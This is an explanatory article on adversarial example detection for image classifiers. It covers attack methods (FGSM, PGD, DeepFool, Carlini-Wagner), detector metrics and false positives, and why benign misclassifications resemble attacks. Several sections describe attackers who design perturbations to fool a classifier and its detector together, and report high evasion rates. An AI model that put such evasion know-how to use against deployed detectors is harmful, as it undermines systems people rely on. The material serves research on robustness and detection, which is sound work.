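# Benign misclassification and false positives in adversarial example detection

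## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and detectors

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can alter an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An adversarial example detector is a separate program that runs alongside the classifier and flags images that look tampered with. It sometimes flags images that nobody has altered, including some that the classifier got wrong without an attacker's help, such as an ordinary photograph of a cat labelled as a dog. This kind of error is called a benign misclassification. Flagging such an image as tampered with is a mistake, even though the classifier's label is wrong.

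### From an image to a label

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. From that list the network computes one score per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

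pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating pᵢ as the probability that the image belongs to class i. The label is the class with the largest pᵢ, and researchers often call that value the classifier's confidence. The formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9.

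Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the label is cat. The margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen class and the runner-up. Here it is 1 in logits, or about 0.46 in probabilities. Authors use both versions, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which one each paper uses.

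The decision boundary is the set of images whose two highest scores tie, which makes the margin zero. An image that crosses the boundary changes label. A small margin suggests that the boundary is near, but the distance also depends on how fast the scores change as the pixels change. For a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, the distance is exactly |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate the distance by searching for the boundary.

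### Adversarial examples

Definitions of an adversarial example differ in how they treat benign misclassifications. Carlini and Wagner (2016) define one as an image close to the original that the classifier labels incorrectly. An unaltered image that the classifier already gets wrong meets this definition, and Carlini and Wagner note that the easiest attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy therefore needs no change in 20% of cases. Their 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, instead requires a label that differs from the one the classifier gave the original. Under this definition, a cat photograph that the classifier labels "dog" would count as adversarial if a small alteration changed its label to "cat", even though the new label is correct.

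Intent is a better criterion for identifying adversarial examples than misclassification. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that somebody designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the mistake happens. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image a wrong label and fails otherwise.

The attacker usually works within a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the distance between the original image and the altered one. Under the L∞ distance, no number in the image may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. A common budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an eight-bit image. L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 counts the altered pixels. Budgets under different distances are hard to compare at a glance. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by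 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows every change that the L∞ budget allows and many others.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong label the image should receive, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the image receives any wrong label. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) report in their review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, that targeted attacks need larger perturbations and succeed less often.

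Four attacks recur throughout the literature on detectors. In all four, the attacker can read the network's weights and so compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's error.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error, in a single step.
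- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.
- DeepFool, the work of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that puts the target class ahead of every other class by a logit margin of κ, a number that the attacker sets.

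Adversarial attacks differ in how far past the decision boundary they move an image. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool as stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just past the boundary. FGSM and PGD have no such stopping rule and can push an image deep into the wrong class. In one CIFAR-10 test by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM fooled a network on 87% of images, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the parameter κ controls this distance. When κ is zero, the target class scores only just above the others, while a larger κ produces a more confident error but requires a larger change to the image.

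### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. One of the simplest scores is 1 minus the classifier's confidence, so inputs classified with low confidence score high. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal activity is from what is normal for the class, or use a second network. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a second network, the verifier, which computes its own class probabilities. The detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. The paper sets a separate threshold for each label so that 95% of benign images with that label score below it. About 5% of benign images therefore raise an alarm.

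That 5% is the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise one. Papers also call this share the detection rate, and the inputs it includes need checking. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the detection rate, but all clean inputs in the false positive rate, including those the classifier mislabels.

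Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and the trade-off can be poor. When Carlini and Wagner retested two detectors trained on adversarial examples, both caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%. The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the detectors.

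The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a detector's performance without depending on any one threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that benign inputs tend to score higher than attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the confidence score directly on CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell to 0.03, so the attacked images almost always appeared more trustworthy than the benign ones.

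AUROC can overstate a detector's practical value because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. On CIFAR-10, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.65 against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack also designed to evade it, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 2.7% of the attacks, so it was less likely to flag an attack than a benign image.

### Attackers who know about the detector

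Many early detectors worked against attackers who ignored them but failed against attackers who knew about them and tried to fool the classifier and detector together. The situation in 2025 and 2026 is only somewhat better. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them in general. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes existing methods as heuristic and routinely bypassed, and *KoALA* (2025) warns that detectors trained on known attacks can degrade under new ones. Both papers propose their own detectors, which creates some incentive to emphasise the weaknesses of existing ones.

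Measurements by Vashagh and Razavi-Far support the same conclusion. On three image collections, they attacked four standard detectors, each with an attack aimed at that detector's own score, and between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks went undetected. Their own verifier, which they had trained on attacks of this kind, missed 51% to 57%. It did much worse against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack under L2 distance, missing about 95% on two of the three collections. That attack had an L2 budget of 3.0, which on the 32-by-32 images in those two collections allows much larger changes than the L∞ attacks used to train the verifier. This may explain part of the drop. The verifier results also come from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests of their own method.

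Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, report a detector that holds up against an informed attacker, but an alarm does not identify a particular image. The detector tests whether a batch of incoming images, as few as ten, could come from the same distribution as a benign reference set. According to the paper, harmless changes in the incoming images may also trigger an alarm.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew. At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate depends on which benign images arrive and how many of them the classifier gets wrong. The attacker's knowledge doesn't affect it, because nobody shapes the benign images to suit the detector.

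### Four groups of input

Two questions sort everything that a detector receives: did somebody alter the image to fool the classifier, and is the label wrong?

| Group | Altered to fool the classifier? | Label | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified benign input | No | Right | A plain false alarm |
| Benign misclassification | No | Wrong | No attack, but a real error |
| Successful attack | Yes | Wrong | The detector has done its job |
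| Failed attack | Yes | Right | A real attack that did no harm |

Benign misclassifications are hard to distinguish from attacks because a detector has no access to the original image and so cannot check directly for alteration. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as a poorly supported label, which attacks and ordinary errors can both produce. For example, the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far is trained to recover the true label. If the classifier labels an unaltered image of a cat as a dog, a verifier that is better at recognising cats will assign less probability to "dog", which raises the detector's score. A good verifier would therefore trigger an alarm even though nobody had attacked the image. Whether that alarm counts as false is disputed and depends on what the detector is for.

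The group can be sizeable. In the same experiments, the classifier mislabelled about 3% of benign test images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 7% in CIFAR-10. It mislabelled about 26% in STL-10, a third collection with ten classes.

Suppose an image classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 benign test images correctly and 500 wrongly, and a detector flags 500 of the 10,000 as adversarial, a false positive rate of 5%. The rate is the same whether the flagged images are all misclassified, so that every alarm points to a wrong label, or all correctly classified, so that every alarm casts doubt on a correct one.

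Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured a false positive rate of 5.55% on 2,000 benign CIFAR-10 images, or about 111 alarms. The classifier had mislabelled about 131 of those images, enough to account for every alarm, but the false positive rate doesn't show how many of the alarms were on mislabelled images.

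## Finding the class pairs a classifier confuses

Most classifiers make a large share of their benign errors by confusing a few pairs of similar classes. To measure how often a detector flags these errors, a tester first has to identify the pairs. The tester also has to check that the errors are real, because standard test sets contain wrong labels that make some correct answers look like errors.

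### The confusion matrix and the pair score

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. The entry nᵢⱼ is the number of test images of class i that the classifier labels as class j. Entries on the diagonal count correct labels, and all others count errors. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with four CIFAR-10 classes and 150 test images of each. In the row for cats, the network labels 60 images "cat", 68 "dog", 20 "automobile" and 2 "truck", so it labels cats "dog" more often than "cat".

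Finding the confusable pairs takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled benign images that it did not see in training, and fill in the matrix. A network often fits its training images almost perfectly, so its errors on them reveal little.
2. Score each pair of classes i and j by (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ), where Nᵢ is the number of test images in class i.
3. Rank the pairs by this score.
4. Report what share of all errors the top pairs hold.

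The pair score is the proportion of images from the two classes that the classifier assigns to the other class of the pair. Suppose the earlier classifier, which mislabels 500 of 10,000 benign test images, was tested on ten classes with 1,000 images each, and that it labels 60 cats as dogs and 50 dogs as cats. The pair score is then 110 / 2,000, or 5.5%, and the pair accounts for 110 of the 500 errors, or 22%. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so each pair would have about 11 errors if they were spread evenly, a tenth of the number for cats and dogs.

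A real classifier gives similar figures. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, and it mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 test images. It labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. These mistakes give a pair score of 6.65% and make up 18.8% of all errors. The next most common errors were cats labelled as birds (28), birds as deer (26) and cats as deer (25).

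The network labelled about two thirds of the dogs it got wrong as cats (67 of 104), but only 40% of the cats it got wrong as dogs (66 of 163). A tester who looked only at the top pair, cat and dog, would miss most of the mislabelled cats.

These results come from a single training run. The pair score is based on 133 errors among 2,000 images, so it could vary between about 5.6% and 7.7% just from the random choice of test images. Retraining the network could change it further.

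### Unequal classes and long class lists

The division by Nᵢ + Nⱼ makes no difference to the ranking when all classes are the same size, as in CIFAR-10. It matters in medical data, where healthy cases often outnumber some diseases. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) reports the full matrix for a network that sorts retinal scans into four classes: CNV (abnormal growth of blood vessels), DME (swelling caused by diabetes), drusen (small deposits under the retina) and normal. The test set has 5,139 normal scans and only 887 with drusen. The matrix gives these pair scores:

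| Pair | Errors, both directions | Pair score | Share of all 543 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNV and drusen | 194 | 4.19% | 35.7% |
| CNV and DME | 103 | 2.10% | 19.0% |
| Drusen and normal | 109 | 1.81% | 20.1% |
| DME and normal | 112 | 1.78% | 20.6% |
| DME and drusen | 17 | 0.83% | 3.1% |
| CNV and normal | 8 | 0.09% | 1.5% |

DME and normal have the second-highest number of errors but only the fourth-highest score, because the score weights every image equally and the normal class is so large. Averaging the two directional error rates instead (2.8% of DME scans labelled normal, 1.5% of normal scans labelled DME) would rank this pair second. CNV and drusen come first either way, but the order of the next three pairs depends on the formula, so it is better to report the counts in both directions.

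The matrix row for drusen shows that the network mislabelled only 4% of the scans that showed drusen, but the column shows that 25% of the scans it labelled "drusen" (285 of 1,137) showed something else. The column's error rate matters for a detector that sets a separate threshold for each predicted label, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier does, because it treats those 1,137 scans as one group.

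Long class lists also make the ranking of pairs less reliable. ImageNet, a standard large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes and 499,500 pairs. Researchers usually test on its validation set, which has 50,000 images, or 50 per class. One more error raises a pair's score by a percentage point, so the ranking depends heavily on chance. Some pairs will reach the top through bad luck and look less confusable on new images. Choosing the pairs on one set of images and measuring them on another removes this bias.

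In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) count the errors for each class pair on validation images, rank the pairs, select the most confused classes and report results on separate test images. The selected classes depend on the classifier, so a tester needs a new confusion matrix for each one. On a collection of 102 kinds of flower, camellia and mallow were among the confused classes for all three networks whose selections they list, while sword lily appeared for only one.

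Another option is to look for groups of classes instead of pairs. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) treats the confusion matrix as a graph with classes as nodes, and searches it for communities of classes that the network mixes up. Its main experiments use CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and therefore 4,950 pairs.

### Why classifiers confuse certain classes

The most obvious cause of confusion is that two classes look alike. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) lists the most frequent confusions of a CIFAR-10 network with a suggested reason for each. Cats and dogs share a face shape and furry texture, and ships and airplanes are both long and horizontal. Some of the reasons have little to do with the animal itself. For example, the paper attributes horses labelled as birds to green backgrounds. These explanations are interpretations and could be wrong even where they sound plausible.

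Xiong and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence for one pair. Their network labelled a sword lily as a bougainvillea, apparently because both classes share a feature at the centre of the flower. After they reduced the network's reliance on that feature, it gave the right label.

Human errors can help show whether the images themselves are ambiguous. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) describes CIFAR-10H, for which 2,750 people sorted CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes as quickly as they could. Their answers form a human confusion matrix to compare with the classifier's. If people and the classifier confuse the same two classes, the images may be the cause. If only the classifier confuses them, it is more likely to have learned a misleading feature. The time pressure probably added some careless mistakes to the human matrix.

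Fine-grained classes make the problem worse, because telling two classes apart may take an expert. ImageNet has many closely related animal classes, including the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, two snakes that look almost identical to a non-expert. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found a photograph of a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, and confirmed the error by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. An earlier relabelling project, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), left out most wildlife classes because they were so hard to label.

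Some images contain several objects, but each has only one correct label in the test set. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a hooded sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes. If a classifier answers "computer keyboard", the answer counts as an error even though the photograph shows a keyboard. Volkov and colleagues explain that the original label usually reflects the search query that retrieved the image, which often does not name the most prominent object.

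A classifier can perform poorly on a class without confusing it with any one other class. In the four-class textbook example, the network was trained on only 90 images of trucks and 400 images of each other class. It mislabelled most of the test trucks, and the errors were spread across the other three classes. A lack of training data can therefore cause many benign misclassifications even when the classes don't closely resemble each other.

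### When the test label is wrong

The confusion matrix treats the test set's labels as correct, which is a poor assumption for ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set, with access to several models' predictions, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. This includes the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

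It is often unclear whether a label is wrong or ambiguous. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) sorts ImageNet's label errors into types. Some labels are wrong, such as "stopwatch" for a digital watch. Some images contain several objects but have only one label. Other labels belong to a class that is hard to separate from the right one, as with "screen" and "monitor". Labels can also be too broad or too narrow, as when an agaric is labelled "mushroom" although ImageNet has a class for each. Volkov and colleagues treat some pairs, including "laptop" and "notebook computer", as equivalent and accept either answer.

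The amount of ambiguity also depends on the annotation rules. Four earlier projects found more than one valid label for 11.0% to 21.6% of images, compared with 33.3% in the new labels. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their initial instruction to label every visible object. They later limited the instruction to objects that people notice on first viewing.

Correcting the labels barely changes the accuracy of the best networks, but it changes which images count as errors. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% with the original labels and 91.38% with the corrected ones on the 48,114 images that contain a valid class. The original label was wrong for 4,150 of these images. Their results imply that EVA-02 gave a valid label to about 1,400 of the 4,150, and these answers made up a third of its roughly 4,170 apparent errors under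 the original labels. About as often, in at least 1,360 cases, EVA-02 gave the same wrong label as the test set and was marked correct.

A detector test that used the old labels would therefore put many images in the wrong group. About a third of EVA-02's supposed benign misclassifications would actually be correctly classified, and an alarm on any of them would simply be a false alarm. The new labels also have errors. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and the model predictions may have influenced them.

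Label errors are especially common among the images that classifiers get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of 10,980 images that models tend to fail on, about half of them from ImageNet. The paper matched 5,646 of the images to ImageNet's validation set and checked them against ReaL, an earlier relabelling project. ReaL's raters had rejected every proposed class for 39% of the matched images, compared with 6% across the whole validation set. The paper estimates that 36% to 44% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, depending on whether it applies a statistical correction.

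The same selection happens whenever a tester collects benign misclassifications. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 labels in the running example are wrong, and that the classifier gives the true class for 80 of those 100 images. Those 80 correct answers then count as errors and make up 16% of the 500 apparent errors. A tester can find most of them by having people inspect the 500 images, which is far less work than checking all 10,000.

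### Attacked images often end up in the same classes

Untargeted attacks produce some wrong labels much more often than others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) observed that attacked images of cats tend to be classified as dogs, and that the network's internal representations of the two classes lie close together. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared confusion matrices under attack on six image datasets. The matrices were roughly symmetric, so if attacks often turned class A into class B, they also often turned B into A. The classes confused with each other usually had similar shapes or meanings, such as the digits 6 and 8.

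Even very small changes to an image follow this pattern. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) studied attacks that change a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. On one network, these attacks easily got dogs classified as cats but almost never as ships, even when "ship" was the target.

*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) found that attacks mostly changed the label to a class similar to the original in both appearance and meaning. In a few cases, the new class had a similar visual pattern but was unrelated in meaning.

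Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made the largest measurement in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to alter 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks had all classified correctly. They computed each attack on one network and tested the altered image on the others, which is known as a transfer attack. In 289,244 cases, an altered image fooled another network.

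In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the fooled network's top five classes for the unaltered image. The correct class ranked first, so the other four were wrong classes. A label chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes would be one of those four only 0.4% of the time. The rate was almost the same for both attacks, at 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner.

Ozbulak and colleagues also measured how often the wrong label came from the same broad category as the original. For canines the figure was 84.6%, so an attacked dog usually became another canine. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, however, which makes this outcome fairly likely even by chance. The table compares several categories with the rate that random wrong labels would give:

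| Category | Classes | Label stays in category | Expected at random | Label in original top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Relative to chance, attacked images of felines stay in their category more often than those of canines. Attacked images of mechanisms hardly ever do, yet almost two thirds of their new labels come from the classifier's top five predictions for the original image. The classifier's runner-up classes are therefore a better guide to where attacked images end up than categories based on meaning. This is a reason to find confusable pairs from the classifier's outputs instead of guessing them from the class names.

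The study has several limits. The PGD budget was 38/255, almost five times the common 8/255, because Ozbulak and colleagues wanted many attacks to transfer. All the cases are transfer attacks, and an attacker with access to the fooled network could steer images towards other classes. Requiring all seven networks to classify an image correctly also removed more than 60% of the validation set, probably including many of the most ambiguous images. The paper also gives the number of labels in the top five as 215,717, or "approximately 71%", but that number is 74.6% of 289,244. The breakdown by attack agrees with 71.1%, so the count is probably wrong.

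Networks trained to resist attacks also favour certain wrong classes. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) studied six CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. For each class, they computed a Class False Positive Score, the share of all misclassified images that were given that class's label. If 100 of the 500 errors in the running example were labelled "cat", the score for cat would be 0.2, compared with 0.1 if the errors were spread evenly over the ten classes.

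The name of this score is easy to misread in work on detectors because its "false positives" are classifier errors, not a detector's false alarms.

Cat and airplane had the highest scores on unaltered images. Cat also had the highest score on blurred or noisy images, and many of the wrong labels under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 were "cat". Deer had the fewest correct labels under that attack, but a targeted attack succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the region of images labelled "cat" is easy to reach from almost any other class.

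These errors favor a single class, unlike the roughly symmetric pairs in the 2021 comparison, and the pair score can miss them. If the classifier mislabels a few images from each of the other nine classes as one class, that class may have no high-scoring pair and still account for many errors. Adding up the errors in each column of the confusion matrix reveals such a class.

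## Why a benign misclassification can look like an attack

A benign misclassification and a successful attack often show the same signs. In both, the label doesn't match the image, the margin is often small, and the network's internal features often lie between those of two classes.

### Two cats labelled "dog"

Suppose a classifier labels two photographs of cats "dog". The first is an unaltered photograph of a long-haired cat, taken from an angle that makes it look like a dog. The second shows an ordinary cat, which the classifier labelled correctly until an attacker changed the pixels slightly.

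A network processes an image in layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Early layers respond mostly to edges and patches of texture, and later layers to larger patterns such as ears and faces. The last layer before the logits produces a list of numbers called the feature vector. The average feature vector of many images from one class is a prototype for that class, and the network usually gives an image the label of a prototype close to the image's own feature vector.

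The long-haired cat's fur and outline resemble a dog's, so the early layers pick up some dog-like patterns. By the last layer, the image's feature vector lies between the cat and dog prototypes, slightly closer to the dog prototype.

An attack can give an image of a cat features similar to those of a benign cat image misclassified as a dog. If the first layer multiplies the original image x by a matrix W, the altered image x + δ gives Wx + Wδ, which is almost the same as Wx because δ is tiny. *AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes how later layers magnify such small differences until the label changes. The attacker chooses δ so that the magnified difference points towards "dog". *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina) describes this as a shift away from the prototype of the true class and towards that of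 a wrong one. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes, such as DeepFool, leaves the feature vector between the two prototypes.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Frog logit | Label | Margin in logits | 1 minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, unaltered | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Cat | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary cat, weak attack | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0 | Dog | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Long-haired cat, unaltered | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0 | Dog | 0.3 | 0.44 |
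| Ordinary cat, strong attack | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0 | Dog | 8.0 | Below 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.4, a detector that uses 1 minus the confidence as its score flags both the weakly attacked cat and the long-haired cat but misses the strong attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the strong attack would also flag the other three images.

The long-haired cat's features are dog-like from the first layer onwards, while the attacked cat's become dog-like only in the later layers. A detector that compares layers might detect this difference, but one that uses only the final features or the logits cannot.

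### Evidence that the signs overlap

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured one shared sign directly. They flipped each image from left to right and compared the class probabilities before and after. A flipped cat is still a cat, so the probabilities should barely change. Their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

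D = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c),

where p_c is the probability of class c for the original image, q_c is the probability for the flipped one, and the sum runs over all classes. The score is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If flipping changes the probabilities of cat, dog and frog from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the score is about 0.001. If it changes them from 0.42, 0.56 and 0.02 to 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, so that the label switches from "dog" to "cat", the score is about 0.15.

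On 5,000 ImageNet images, correctly classified images tended to have low scores, while benign misclassifications and attacks tended to have higher ones. Attacked images changed the most, and the score separated them fairly well from benign misclassifications, but it was worse at separating benign misclassifications from correctly classified images. The attacks in this comparison were targeted, and Bahat and colleagues assigned the target labels at random in their tests. Most target labels were therefore unrelated to the image's content, which may have made the attacks easier to distinguish from ordinary confusions between similar classes.

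Chen and colleagues found a similar overlap inside the network. Their "local gradient" measures how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to small changes in the output of one hidden layer. In a CIFAR-10 network, this gradient was up to a thousand times larger for attacked images than for benign ones. It was also very large for images they had altered with random noise until the label changed. They trained a detector on benign images and these noisy images, without any of the standard attacks, and report that it recognised both attacks and naturally misclassified images.

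Adding noise until a network fails is itself a crude attack, so the noisy images are weak evidence about benign misclassifications. The result for naturally misclassified images is more relevant, and it suggests that the detector had learned to recognise errors in general.

Some benign misclassifications are also very close to the decision boundary. *Facial Attributes* (2018) used standard attack methods in reverse, searching for imperceptible changes that would make the classifier label a misclassified photograph correctly. It calls an image that can be corrected this way a "natural adversarial" image. Such an image is just across the boundary from its true class, as are the images that many attacks produce.

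### Distance to the nearest error

Random noise can show how close a correctly classified image is to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines the error set as all the inputs a classifier gets wrong. Attacks and random noise can both move an image into this set. If noise does so even occasionally, a much smaller change in the right direction usually can too.

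The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at distance d from the boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n numbers. Only the part of the noise that is perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the value of n. The probability μ that the noisy image crosses the boundary is therefore

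μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of σ√n, or 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. An attacker who moves the image straight toward the boundary needs a change only about a twenty-fourth as long.

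Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted.

One ImageNet example shows the value and limits of the formula. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error only 0.024 away, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. An estimate based on the rate of one error under noise can therefore be much larger than the distance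 to the nearest error of any kind.

Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of image space. In these slices, the error caused by noise and the error found by PGD lay in the same connected region. The PGD error differed only in being closer to the original image, which a detector has no access to.

A related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean image can be further away. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but was no more accurate under noise,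 which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that violates the flatness assumption.

Cameras, transmission and file compression all degrade images without an attacker, and the resulting errors can be hard to tell from attacks. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. Its accuracy was 57% under the strongest Gaussian noise in a standard benchmark, but 10% on the benchmark's published files, which had the same kind of noise but were compressed as JPEGs. The network labelled one image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. Compression, meant only to shrink the file, had moved the image to an unrelated class through a change that people find hard to see, as an attack would.

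### Attacks that stay on the data manifold

Ford and colleagues' calculations concern noisy images. But many benign misclassifications, such as that of the long-haired cat, involve clean photographs, and these cases may differ from attacks in an important way.

Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. An image made of 3,072 random pixel values looks like static. Researchers often picture the realistic images as a curved surface within the larger space of possible images, and call this surface the data manifold. Moving along the manifold changes something meaningful, such as the angle of a head, while moving off it adds patterns that real images do not contain.

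Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks leave the manifold. They wrote a program that takes the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them, so the manifold is exactly the set of images the program can produce. After attacking a letter with PGD, they searched for the closest image the program could have produced with the same font and letter. It was almost always the original. The attacked image was therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A cruder test on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

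Stutz and colleagues then created attacks that stay on the manifold by changing the settings from which a generator produces the image, rather than changing pixels directly. For the synthetic letters, the generator is the original program. For other collections, they trained a neural network to approximate the generator. An altered image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong but the true class is still the most probable given the image. On-manifold attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were much harder to find than ordinary attacks.

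Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning realistic images that the classifier has not learned to label correctly. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the error rate on ordinary test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed.

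An on-manifold adversarial example could be identical to an image that nobody had altered. A detector that examines one image at a time could not then tell whether the image came from an attacker. Ordinary attacks move the image off the manifold, and a detector may be able to measure how far.

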